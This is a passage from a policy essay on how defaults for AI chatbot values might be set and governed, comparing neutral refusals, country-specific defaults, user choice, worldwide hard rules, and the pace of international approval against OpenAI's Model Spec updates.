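A chatbot can decline to say whether abortion should be legal and explain the main arguments instead. Among people who accept that the question is open, this is about as neutral as a fallback can be. But it favours those who want the system to express no opinion, so they gain when agreement between the two majorities is delayed.

Somebody still has to decide which questions are open. If a chatbot presented a well-established fact as one view among several, it would help those who deny the fact. A government might also want the chatbot not to take a side on its treatment of political prisoners.

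Requests for help are harder, because refusing has a practical effect. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and the chatbot should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI uses the example to illustrate intellectual freedom and a non-judgmental approach, but someone who thinks it wrong to help sell tobacco could fairly say that the chatbot has taken a side. Refusing would take the opposite side. Similarly, refusing to write anything sexual is a 0 on the ten-point scale for fiction.

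### A different default for each country

Country-specific defaults would avoid applying one answer to everyone when governments or their citizens disagree. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company localizes a single model for different places. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods.

OpenAI sets some rules that local versions of its models cannot override. These red lines apply to every deployment, including those it develops with governments. They forbid using its models for terrorism, persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

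OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must tell users in the response what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it has added.

A government that builds its own service on the model may have more freedom, because OpenAI normally lets developers instruct the model to take a particular point of view. OpenAI also interprets and enforces the red lines itself, so countries depend on the company to apply them consistently.

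Governments that like their national default would gain from delay. A country that wants 1 on the ten-point scale and already has 1 would have no reason to accept 5 to reach agreement. Country defaults are fairly neutral between countries, but not between a government and its critics at home, or between a national majority and a minority that disagrees.

### Leaving the choice to the user

If the fallback were each user's own choice, delay would mainly benefit people content to choose for themselves, but also the developer, which would design the menu. A system could ask every new user to choose before the first conversation, so that nobody received default values without choosing them. Even then, the order and wording of the options could influence the choice, and many people would probably pick the first option that seemed acceptable.

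OpenAI already lets its model adjust its tone or style to what a user seems to want, but the model should change its approach to truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. This makes users less likely to get one-sided answers without realising it. Letting the user choose is the most neutral fallback when the result affects only the user, but it is much less neutral when the user wants to do something to somebody else.

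### Which defaults need one worldwide answer

One country's choice needs worldwide agreement when it can seriously harm people elsewhere. If a chatbot helped users in one country make a biological weapon, people everywhere would be at risk. But readers in Brazil lose little if a chatbot writes tamer love scenes in Indonesia.

By this test, most of the rules that need one answer are hard rules rather than defaults. OpenAI lets users and businesses override its defaults but not its hard rules, which mostly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm and with breaking the law. A worldwide rule against helping to make weapons would be of little use if users could override it.

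For such rules, the safest fallback is to keep the prohibition until both majorities agree to relax it. This favours caution, and delay benefits anyone who wants the prohibition. But when the possible harm is a pandemic, a mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken permission. The argument is weaker if the prohibition is so broad that it also blocks vaccine research. Scientists might then accept a proposal that relaxes the rule much further than they want, just as voters with a bad bridge might accept an extravagant new one.

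Some harms cross only certain borders. If a campaign in one country uses a chatbot to persuade voters in another, the countries concerned could agree on a rule without asking the whole world. A worldwide vote would also be a poor way to settle what a chatbot presents as true, because neither a country's choice nor a double majority can change whether a vaccine works.

That leaves few value defaults that seem to need a worldwide vote. Users can mostly settle questions of taste, manners and personal belief for themselves, with country or developer defaults for those who do not choose.

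### How quickly an approved default goes out of date

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. Since the first version in 2024, OpenAI has added rules for autonomous agents, images and other media, and users under 18. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it would no longer publish a blog post for every update.

International bodies are much slower. The Council of the Global Environment Facility normally waits about six months between receiving a motion and voting on it. If an AI body followed the same timetable, a text written to cover the three months after members received it would be about three months out of date when they voted. The Swiss wait of nearly two years or more to vote on the new European Union agreements suggests that a formal referendum would take even longer.

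The body could save time by approving general principles and leaving the details to developers, but this would give the developers much of the power back. OpenAI points out that "be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle what to do in every case. Two companies could accept the same principle and still train their systems to handle a white lie differently.

A detailed text does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind updates to the document and models can apply what they have learned in unintended ways. If the fallback is the last approved default, each new model would therefore have to be tested to check that it still follows that default. OpenAI has published a set of tests for its own rules, and outside examiners could use similar tests.

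New AI abilities would also need a temporary rule, because developers are unlikely to wait six months for a vote. If the developer's temporary rule stayed in force until both majorities rejected it, either majority could keep it in place by refusing to act, but if it lapsed after a year unless both approved it, either could end it the same way. The body could reduce both risks by deciding in advance which existing rule would apply after the year, choosing one that people could tolerate while they negotiated.
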